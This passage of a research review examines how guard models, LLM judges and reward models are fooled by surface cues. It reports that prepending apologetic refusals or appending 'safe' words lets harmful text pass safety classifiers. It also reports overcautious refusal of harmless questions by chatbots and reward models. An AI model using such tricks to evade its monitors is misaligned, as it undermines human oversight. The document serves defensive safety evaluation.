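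An attacker could also use more than three refusals. With six, the smaller GuardReasoner's rate rose from 21.7% to 28.1%, though WildGuard's hardly changed.

### Wording or meaning

A guard could make these errors by adding up words typical of refusals, without detecting the act of refusing. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving WildGuard parts of a refusal. A fragment that names the request without declining it caused no failures. A bare statement of inability produced a failure rate of 4.6%, and completing the sentence raised it to 21.4%. The rate was 7.1% for an apology alone, 16.0% for an apology with a bare statement of inability, and 37.7% for the full apologetic refusal.

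The fragment contains words from the full refusal but doesn't change the verdict, which is evidence against simple keyword counting. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the verdict changes only when the score crosses the cut-off. If each word adds a small, fixed amount to the score, the fragment could fall short of the cut-off while the full refusal crosses it.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard responds more strongly the more completely a sentence expresses a refusal. Their results could also be explained by WildGuard recognising particular phrases from its training data, WildGuardMix. The complete sentences occur most often in that dataset, so each added part also brings the text closer to the training data. When the researchers tried a different refusal that was just as complete, WildGuard's failure rate was only 7.1%. For the smaller GuardReasoner, however, the same sentence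 was more effective than any of the original three. WildGuard may depend more on familiar phrases, and GuardReasoner on something closer to the idea of refusing.

Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. These labels show that when a refusal cue changed a guard's verdict to harmless, the guard often had not mistaken the whole response for a refusal. WildGuard relabelled the response as a refusal in 62% of these cases, and the larger Qwen3Guard did so in only 19%. In the rest, the guards still labelled the response as compliance while judging it harmless.

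Deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult even without an attack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard's refusal labels with those of three people on ordinary chatbot responses. WildGuard agreed with the majority 89.5% of the time. Many of the disputed responses stated a limitation and then gave partial help. WildGuard labelled these as refusals, while the people disagreed among themselves.

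Harmless text other than refusals can also mislead WildGuard. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, surrounded 50 harmful responses with harmless answers, and WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 100%.

### How far the training data explain the failures

The guards trained on the two audited datasets were the most vulnerable overall, and refusals barely affected the two trained on Aegis2.0 data. This pattern would be expected if the training data caused the problem. But Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) also labelled refusals as safe in *Aegis2.0*, so the datasets do not differ in whether they link refusals to harmlessness.

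They added more kinds of safe response. The model that wrote most of their responses tended to comply with harmful requests, so they had a second model write 5,200 safe replies. Some of these refused directly, while others offered a different kind of help, explained the possible consequences or steered the conversation elsewhere. In WildGuardMix, by contrast, 82% of the harmless responses to harmful prompts are refusals.

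Varied safe responses could help even though refusals still predict safety. If many safe responses contain no refusal, a guard that relies on refusal wording will misclassify them, and training will push it to detect harmful content instead. But nothing in this approach directly penalises a guard for relying on a refusal when one is present. That would require examples labelled "harmful" in which a refusal comes before harmful text.

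The comparison between the guards can't establish the cause, because they differ in other ways. NVIDIA based the smaller Nemotron guard on Google's Gemma 3 and, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), also trained it to keep conversations on topic. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) notes that WildGuard uses a Mistral model. The starting model probably isn't the whole explanation, since Ghosh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. However, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted only a small number of parameters, which may also have limited what their guard learned. A proper test would train the same model in the same way on both datasets, then supplement one dataset with harmful responses that contain refusals.

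Feng and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of each of three guards, in three positions on two test sets. The smaller version failed more often in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average gap within each family was 6 to 7.5 percentage points. This is inconvenient for operators, who may prefer a small guard because it has to check every message. But a larger guard isn't necessarily safer than a smaller one from another family. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, is an example.

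### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them, by finding the attention heads and neurons (small processing units) that produce the error and switching them off.

For most of the guards, they began with 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed a correct verdict to "harmless". They also used 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses, to preserve the guard's normal behaviour. Each head and neuron got a switch, and training adjusted only the switches, leaving the guard's own parameters fixed. It minimised this loss:

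$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-M) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

$M$ is the set of switches, with 1 for a part that stays on and 0 for a part that is rejected and switched off. The first term is small when the parts that stay on give the correct outputs. The second is small when reversing every switch, so that only the rejected parts are on, reproduces the mistaken verdicts. The third grows with the number of parts switched off. Afterwards, the researchers permanently set the rejected parts to zero, so the repaired guard runs as fast as the original.

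The table shows failure rates for refusals added to the start of WildGuardTest responses. The false alarm counts are out of 1,406 harmless responses with nothing added, and are calculated from the F1 scores and catch rates that Feng and colleagues report.

| Guard | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
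| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 69 | 72 |
| Mean | 16.4% | 3.4% | 52 | 81 |

The mean failure rate fell by 79%. It fell by similar proportions on two other test sets and for refusals in the middle or at the end of a response, although the researchers had set the switches using only refusals at the start. The same parts of a guard therefore seem to be involved wherever the refusal appears.

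All seven guards raised more false alarms after the repair, and the number more than doubled for both versions of Llama Guard 3. Those two also caught more harmful text, so they may have become more likely to flag text in general. Fewer of their verdicts would then be close enough to the cut-off for a refusal to change them. More flagging can't be the main explanation for WildGuard's improvement, because its failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9% with only 18 more false alarms.

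After the repair, the five guards that report refusals still identified 96.9% of genuine refusals on average, down from 98.9%. This suggests that a guard can detect a refusal without automatically labelling the whole response safe.

Both heads and neurons mattered. When the researchers switched off only heads in WildGuard, its failure rate was still 16.0%. Switching off only neurons reduced the rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses instead of 67%. A guard that catches little has few correct verdicts to lose, so a low failure rate is meaningful only alongside the share of harmful text it catches.

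The tests of the repaired guards used the same three refusals as the repair. They show that the repair carries over to other positions and other harmful texts, but not whether it still works when an attacker rewords the refusal.

### Apologies in front of LLM judges

An apology can also influence an LLM judge that compares two answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of chatbot answers to safety-related prompts. The judges chose the safer answer or declared a tie. The researchers put the same apologetic refusal in front of various answers and left the rest unchanged.

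In their tie test, a judge compared each answer with a copy that began with the apology but was otherwise identical, so the right verdict was always a tie. The researchers measured net preference, the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage the original won. It ranges from −100 to 100. A judge would score zero if it always declared a tie or if it picked each version equally often.

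Their win-rate test was closer to how developers use judges. The researchers compared answers from two chatbots and measured how much one chatbot's win rate changed when all its answers began with the apology. In both tests, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in win rate (points) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
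| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the copy with an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the copy without one, so it would mark down a chatbot for apologising.

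The changes in win rate are much smaller because the answers in those pairs also differ in other ways. In the tie test, the apology is the only difference, so even a slight preference for it can decide every comparison. When the answers themselves differ, that preference changes the result only if the judge would otherwise rate them about equally safe. The win-rate test is therefore a better measure of how much the apology affects a judge's decisions, although the tie test does show whether the judge favors or penalizes it.

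A 15-point change is still large enough to lift a chatbot from winning half its comparisons to winning 65%. Random variation can't explain it, because no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points when the researchers ran it again on the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but these changes largely cancelled out. However, real chatbots don't open every answer with an apology, so differences in how often they apologise would usually have a smaller effect.

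The last column shows that checking a judge against human verdicts isn't enough to detect a bias toward apologies. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but matched human verdicts less often than most of the other judges, while Llama 3 70B matched them most often and still had a net preference of 66. If safe answers in a test set usually contain apologies, a judge that rewards apologies will match human verdicts because of the apologies rather than the safety of the answers.

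### Combining several judges

A jury combines the verdicts of several LLM judges by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of the larger model from each family, a jury of the smaller ones, and a selected jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They picked Command R Plus because it was hard to mislead. The other two agreed well with people and had opposite biases, with Llama favouring the first answer and Claude the second.

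The selected jury was the least affected of the three, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judges. It still favoured apologies, which is unsurprising because two of its three members, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, prefer apologetic answers. A jury cancels a bias only if its members lean in different directions or most of them don't share it. The researchers chose the members using results from the same tests, so the jury might do worse on new data.

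The choice of jurors also matters with recent models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an instruction meant to make medical chatbots less overconfident. The instruction reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. GPT-5.4-nano labelled substantially more answers unsafe. A jury of mostly strict judges would also be strict, however many members it had.

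### Newer judges

All 11 judges in *Safer or Luckier?* date from 2023 and 2024. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several later models, along with GPT-4o mini, as judges of 300 harmful replies. Each judge labelled one reply at a time as safe or unsafe. The researchers added a refusal to the start of each reply and counted how often a correct "unsafe" verdict became "safe". They also estimated how often each judge changed its verdict when the text stayed the same.

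| Judge | Verdicts changed to "safe" by an opening refusal | Verdicts that varied with no change of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general grading prompt | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only grading prompt | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

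Only GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4 were clearly affected. Adding the refusal changed 58 of GPT-4o mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and two from "safe" to "unsafe". Asking each judge three times and taking the majority verdict made little difference. GPT-4o mini's rate fell only to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 4's stayed at 8.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly stricter, if anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard that reasons about a written policy, was unaffected.

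The added text also presented the reply as hypothetical, so the refusal may not account for all the changed verdicts. There is still strong evidence that these changes were errors. The harmful text was identical in both versions, and people who checked 44 cases in which a judge had changed its verdict on a harmful reply found that the judge was wrong in every one.

The errors varied by topic. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 46% of the replies containing disinformation and 44% of those with sexual content, but on none of the 17 about malware or hacking. A refusal may have more influence when the judge has to decide whether prose is harmful enough to count than when the reply contains working code.

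Both studies tested GPT-4o mini. It had a net preference of 76 for apologies when comparing near-identical answers, but an opening refusal changed only about a fifth of its verdicts on single replies. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate of changed verdicts on single replies therefore doesn't show that it would declare a tie between near-identical answers. The newer general-purpose models tested were their makers' small or mid-sized ones, so the results don't directly measure the most capable judges available in late 2026.

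### What to tell a judge

The two rows for GPT-4o mini differ only in the grading prompt. The general prompt instructed the judge to mark a reply unsafe if it began by refusing and then gave harmful details, but the refusal still changed a fifth of the verdicts. A shorter prompt instructed the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. With this prompt, the refusal changed 1.7% of the verdicts.

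Warnings like the one that failed are now common. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) is instructed to count a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer, not a refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which a refusal sentence does not cancel help already given. These rules define the right verdict, but the GPT-4o mini result shows that a judge may not apply them reliably.

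A capable judge can do well when it is told that warnings and disclaimers do not make harmful help safe. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was given this instruction and missed 3 of 366 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe ones. However, many of those responses came from attacks designed to stop a chatbot from refusing, so few of them probably opened with a refusal.

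Instructions may also have limited effect on judges. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with safety policies that differed from the usual ones. The judges mostly kept applying their existing standard of what is unsafe. An instruction to ignore a refusal should be easier to follow, because it doesn't require a new definition of harm.

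Making judges stricter could also lead them to label more safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues found that the LLM judges in their benchmark already tended to make this error. A change that helps judges catch harmful replies with added refusals therefore also needs testing on safe replies, including genuine refusals, which some classifiers wrongly mark down.

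## Harmless requests and refusals that mention harm

Harmless text often contains words associated with harm. A programmer may ask how to kill a Python process, or a chatbot may mention bombs when refusing to explain how to make one. A classifier that relies on words like "kill" and "bomb" would wrongly flag both, much as Perspective did with "not an idiot".

### How XSTest works

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this problem in chatbots, and researchers now also use it on guard models. It has 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning ("kill a Python process"), a figure of speech ("kill time") or a harmless target (killing weeds). Others mention violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or concern a historical event. The rest are about absurd cases of discrimination, such as whether white grapes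 should have children, and private details of public bodies or fictional characters.

The researchers then made small edits to the harmless questions to produce 200 harmful ones, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". The harmful questions reveal models that do well on the harmless ones only because they never refuse. An early Mistral model fully or partly refused only four of the 250 harmless questions, but it fully answered 64% of the harmful ones.

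Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With its original system prompt, it refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model had learned to react to certain words regardless of context. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in its safety training data, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published it.

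Apologetic wording also caused one of their methods to overcount refusals. The method counted any reply that opened with "I'm sorry" or a similar phrase as a refusal, including one that expressed sympathy for the death of the user's hamster. It gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on the harmless questions, while people who read the replies put the rate at 8.4%, including partial refusals.

None of the ten types tests negation, so a guard could do well on XSTest and still mishandle "not".

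### Guard models on XSTest

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested six guards by having them label XSTest questions as harmful or harmless. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested a much smaller guard called LEG. The table combines both sets of results but omits one of two similar Aegis guards. The error rates are calculated from the published scores and the number of questions of each kind.

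| Guard | Harmful questions missed | False alarms on harmless questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.5% | 1.2% | 94.8 |
| LEG large, trained on WildGuardMix | 11.5% | 1.6% | 92.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 87.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23.0% | 2.8% | 85.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 13.5% | 19.6% | 82.0 |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 11.0% | 30.4% | 78.4 |
| LEG large, trained on Aegis2.0 | 18.5% | 22.0% | 78.0 |

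Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with five published guards, using scores from an earlier paper. The best were Llama Guard 2 (88.9) and the larger Llama Guard 3 (88.4), followed by DuoGuard (82.3), a small ShieldGemma (69.4) and the smallest Llama Guard 3 (43.4). LEG scored higher than all five, but the comparison didn't include WildGuard, which scored about two points higher than LEG in the other study. That gap is too small to rank the two, since the larger Llama Guard 3's score differs by three points between the papers. LEG's advantage is its smaller size, with 304 million parameters to WildGuard's 7 billion. It checks a prompt in about a quarter of the time the smallest Llama Guard 3 needs.

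LEG labels the whole prompt and each word as safe or unsafe in context. To get word labels for training, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They kept the model's word labels only if it accepted the true premise and rejected the false one.

LEG's training also uses statistics about individual words. If a word $t$ appears $c_t^{\text{safe}}$ times in safe contexts and $c_t^{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, its weight is

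$$\delta_t = \frac{|c_t^{\text{safe}} - c_t^{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_t^{\text{safe}} + c_t^{\text{unsafe}} + \epsilon}$$

when its label in the current prompt matches its more common use, and zero otherwise ($\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Suppose "kill" is unsafe in 90 of 100 cases. Its weight is then 0.8 in "How to kill someone?", so a mistake there can cost the model up to 80% more than usual. In "How to kill a computer process?" the weight is zero and a mistake costs the normal amount. The extra penalty therefore strengthens the usual association and does nothing for the exceptions, which are what XSTest tests.

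The training data probably matter more to LEG's XSTest score than the word labels do. LEG flagged 1.6% of the harmless questions after training on WildGuardMix and 22% after training on Aegis2.0. The word labels may have helped too. An otherwise similar classifier trained on WildGuardMix without them flagged 6.4% of the harmless questions and missed 15% of the harmful ones. But in a smaller version of LEG, adding word labels left the false alarm rate unchanged at 5.6% and slightly increased the misses.

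On XSTest, WildGuard raised the fewest false alarms, and NemoGuard, which was trained on Aegis2.0, raised more than ten times as many. The two training datasets had the opposite effect in Feng and colleagues' test of added refusals, which misled WildGuard most often and hardly affected the guards trained on Aegis2.0 data. These results don't contradict each other, because XSTest involves prompts and the other test involves responses, but a guard's resistance to one kind of misleading wording is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

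Even for prompts, WildGuard's low false alarm rate on XSTest didn't hold on OR-Bench, a larger benchmark for needless refusals. WildGuard caught 99.2% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, but only 39.9% of its flags were correct, which works out to roughly 1,000 false alarms, compared with three on XSTest.

### Measuring keyword bias

Tasawong and colleagues wanted to know whether guards judge prompts by individual words. They first measured how strongly each word $w$ in a guard's training data goes with each label $y$, using local mutual information:

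$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among prompts with the word than overall. Multiplying by $p(w,y)$, the frequency of the word and label together, favours common words. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmful. A word with $p(w,y) = 0.01$ that goes with "harmful" 90% of the time scores 0.0059 (using natural logarithms). A word a hundred times rarer that always goes with "harmful" scores 0.00007.

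The highest-scoring words are therefore mostly ordinary. In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of "safe" were the question mark and words used to ask questions, because harmless prompts tended to be questions. Harmful prompts were more often commands, so words like "write", "create" and "generate" became signs of harm. An innocent request to write something could then look suspicious.

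The researchers listed the 100 words most associated with each label and ran two experiments. In the first, they made prompts from up to 100 words chosen at random from the "harmful" list. WildGuard and NemoGuard generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which didn't happen with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The researchers counted every flag as a false alarm because the prompts contained no request. Real users don't write such prompts, so the experiment shows that the words affect the classifiers, but not how often they cause false alarms in practice.

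In the second, they added words from the "safe" list to the end of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. WildGuard then missed 20 of the prompts, and NemoGuard missed 135. Judging by their catch rates on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without these words. The added words therefore caused WildGuard to miss about another 2% of the prompts and NemoGuard another 14%.

Tasawong and colleagues also use the word lists to explain the benchmark results. In WildGuard's training data, words from the "safe" list make up 33% of the average harmless prompt and 10% of the average harmful one. The figure for harmless prompts is 29% in XSTest but only 15% in OR-Bench, so OR-Bench's harmless prompts look more like the harmful ones WildGuard trained on. This is consistent with WildGuard's false alarms on OR-Bench. But "safe" words make up 36% of the harmful questions in XSTest, so a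 guard that judged prompts by these lists would have missed most of them. WildGuard caught 91.5%, so keyword bias evidently affects its verdicts but doesn't determine them.

They then tried to remove the bias from WildGuard without retraining it. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys most of its meaning but keeps the words, so the guard's score for the shuffled version estimates how much the words contribute by themselves. Part of that score can then come off the original:

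$$f_{\text{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{do}(X))$$

Here $f$ is the guard's raw score, $\text{do}(X)$ is the shuffled prompt, $\lambda$ depends on the share of words from one of the lists, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

| Correction, averaged over six benchmarks | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Full correction for "harmful" words | 86.3% | 75.0% |
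| Full correction for "safe" words | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, just as moving the cut-off would. At best, F1 rose from 79.6 to 80.8. The words are sometimes misleading but often informative, and subtracting their effect doesn't make the guard any better at identifying what the user is requesting.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests why training leaves guards and chatbots in this position. Words such as "exploit" are associated with refusals in safety training data and are easier to learn than a user's intent. Once a model has used them to get most examples right, the remaining errors provide little training signal for learning anything else.

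Probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, can have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* measured safety probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telltale words. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The edited prompts must still have contained cues the probes relied on, but those cues now pointed to the wrong label.

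### Refusals that name the harm

A refusal such as "I can't help you make a bomb" shares its most alarming words with instructions for making one. None of the guard studies discussed so far reports how often guards flag genuine refusals as harmful, or whether a refusal that names the harm is more likely to be flagged because of it.

The results of Feng and colleagues do give a rough upper limit on how often these classifiers wrongly flag refusals. WildGuard wrongly flagged 29 of the 1,406 harmless responses in WildGuardTest, which contains about 550 refusals, judging by WildGuard's scores for recognising them. Even if all 29 false alarms were refusals, WildGuard would have flagged only about 5% of refusals. The same limit is about 12% for the larger Qwen3Guard and 14% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. The true rates are probably well below these limits, because some of the false alarms must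 have been responses other than refusals. But these refusals were not chosen for naming the harm, and the rate could be higher among those that do.

WildGuard's training also makes such errors unlikely, because every refusal of a harmful prompt in WildGuardMix is labeled "harmless". Toxicity filters lack this protection. Perspective, for example, flagged 84% of the HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and a refusal that repeats a slur closely resembles those texts.

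### Refusing and answering in RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models score refusals above answers only when they should. It uses 740 pairs of responses, each containing one refusal and one answer. In 490 pairs, the request is harmful and the refusal should score higher. These include 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 154 from XSTest and 136 from Do-Not-Answer. The other 250 pairs use XSTest's harmless questions, and the answer should score higher. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 66% of the 740 pairs right, so the overall score can hide a serious fault.

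*CARMO* (2024) reports results for LLM judges on the same pairs. The table shows how often each model preferred the right response.

| Model | Refusing dangerous requests | Refusing harmful XSTest questions | Answering harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 93.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 84.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
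| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25.0% | 51.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o, as judge | 81.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4, as judge | 79.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, as judge | 75.0% | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, as judge | 73.5% | 83.8% | 98.0% |

Some models do well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones, or the reverse. Qwen1.5 preferred refusals even for most harmless questions, while UltraRM preferred answers even to most dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate these patterns, so the table can't show how common they are. The trade-off is avoidable, since ArmoRM, Starling and GPT-4o did well on both kinds of request. The four judges still show a slight trade-off. GPT-4o was the best at preferring refusals of harmful XSTest questions and the worst at preferring answers to harmless ones, and Llama 3.1 was the reverse. On the harmless questions, though,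 they differed by only seven pairs out of 250.

Much of the variation probably comes from the training data. Lambert and colleagues tested two versions of the Zephyr chatbot that differ only in how their developers filtered the data. One scored 74.3% on the safety pairs and the other 61.0%, a difference the researchers link to the removal of refusals from the data.

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues made the refusal test harder but dropped the harmless questions that a model should answer. Each of the 450 safety items contains one refusal and three responses that comply, and the reward model has to score the refusal highest. Random guessing would score 25%. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%, and the test would not show that it also preferred them for harmless questions.

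Scores on this test are high. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had the best safety score among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, at 96.9%. The Skywork model with the best overall average scored 96.7% on safety. General language models acting as judges scored somewhat lower, with 90.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models by fine-tuning five starting models on either 270,000 comparisons from the Tulu project or 80,000 from Skywork. The smaller Skywork set gave a higher safety score every time, by 5 to 9 points. That gain could equally come from better judgement or a stronger preference for refusals, and only tests on harmless requests would distinguish the two.

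The two-sided results above are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the newer RewardBench 2 scores cover only refusals of harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the best current reward models also prefer answers over refusals when a question is harmless. *RM-Bench* (2024) could be used to check this. Its wrong responses to XSTest's harmless questions are refusals that GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be overcautious, and a separate set of 284 items tests whether reward models prefer refusals of harmful requests.

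A high score may also depend on the exact text of the test. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs in the safety sections of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 and found that nearly all the reward models it tested were fragile, with more severe failures on RewardBench 2. *reWordBench* tests reward models more generally in a similar way.

### Unhelpful or badly worded

A reward model can give a refusal a low score because the refusal doesn't help the user or because of the words it contains. A low score for unhelpfulness is correct when the question is harmless. When the request is dangerous, neither reason justifies a low score, but the remedies differ. A model that gives too much weight to helpfulness needs training examples in which refusing is the better choice, while one that penalizes the word "bomb" needs examples of good refusals that contain it.

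RewardBench can't distinguish these causes, because the refusal and the answer in each pair differ in both helpfulness and wording. Lambert and colleagues interpret UltraRM's low scores on dangerous requests as an excessive preference for helpfulness, but penalizing phrases like "I can't" would produce the same scores.

The high scores on RewardBench 2 also don't rule out a penalty for harmful words. One refusal in the benchmark declines to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun and mentions infections and scarring. The three answers it competes with also discuss tattoo guns. If a reward model deducted points for mentioning tattoo guns, all four responses would lose points and the refusal could still rank first.

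A direct test would compare two refusals of the same request that differ only in whether they name the harm. Neither helps with the request, so a consistent gap between their scores would have to come from the wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used this design to test apologies, but they didn't test naming the harm.

Some developers of LLM judges penalise such wording on purpose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives its judges written criteria for the refusal pairs in a multilingual version of RewardBench. Under these criteria, judges should penalise long refusals that restate risky content for dangerous requests. For offensive requests, they should penalise both complying and "echoing or amplifying offensive content". A refusal that quotes a slur to explain what is wrong with it could therefore lose marks under the same rule as a response that uses the slur as an insult.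 This is an error only if the developer's policy allows refusals to repeat slurs, and a developer may reasonably prefer that they don't. But a judge that ranks a refusal quoting a slur below a response that complies with the offensive request has made a mistake under either policy.

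## How reward models score hedged answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" weakens a writer's commitment to a claim without denying it. "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" names the same capital for Mauritania as "It's Nouakchott". The sentiment program SO-CAL ignored opinions modified by words like "might". Reward models have no such rule and learn how to score hedges from the preferences in their training data.

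In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how an early reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scored confident and hedged answers. They paired questions about capital cities with responses in three styles. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident responses such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged responses implies that people would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

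The gap probably overstates how much hedging affects the score of a real answer. According to the paper's description of the test, each response was only an opening phrase, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and didn't name a city. That is a poor reply even to someone who likes hedges. The model also scored confident wording well below plain statements, so it wasn't simply rewarding confidence.

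### Where the penalty comes from

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the datasets used to train the reward model, in which annotators compared pairs of texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. The researchers concluded that annotators are biased against uncertainty.

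The annotators may instead have rejected hedged texts because they were worse. When the same researchers had nine chatbots answer multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confidently worded ones 53%. If the preference data follow a similar pattern, annotators who cared only about correctness would also have rejected more of the hedged texts. A reward model would learn to penalise hedges in either case.

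The imbalance in the data is also small. Annotators rejected about 53% of the texts that contained a hedge, which under the Bradley–Terry formula would justify a gap well under one point. The missing answers may account for much of the remaining gap.

There is some evidence that the penalty for hedging affects how chatbots write. In the GPT-3 family, the versions before RLHF used more hedges than confident phrases, and the version after RLHF did the opposite.

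### Confidence stated as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test that kept each answer the same and changed only its stated confidence. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response in RewardBench's response pairs, using random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with high confidence, even when RewardBench marks that response as the worse one in its pair. The preference was weaker but still present when the prompt didn't explain the confidence scale.

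To repair this, the researchers fine-tuned existing reward models on four versions of each pair: the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, each with a high number $h$ and a low number $l$. Leaving out the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h) - r(y_c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l) - r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term is small when high confidence raises the score of the better response, and the second is small when low confidence raises the score of the worse one. Each comparison uses the same response on both sides, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing how the confidence number affects the score.

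This method assumes that a rejected response deserves low confidence, but an annotator may have rejected a correct solution because it was clumsy. Leng and colleagues therefore removed pairs with only a slight preference from the datasets that recorded preference strength.

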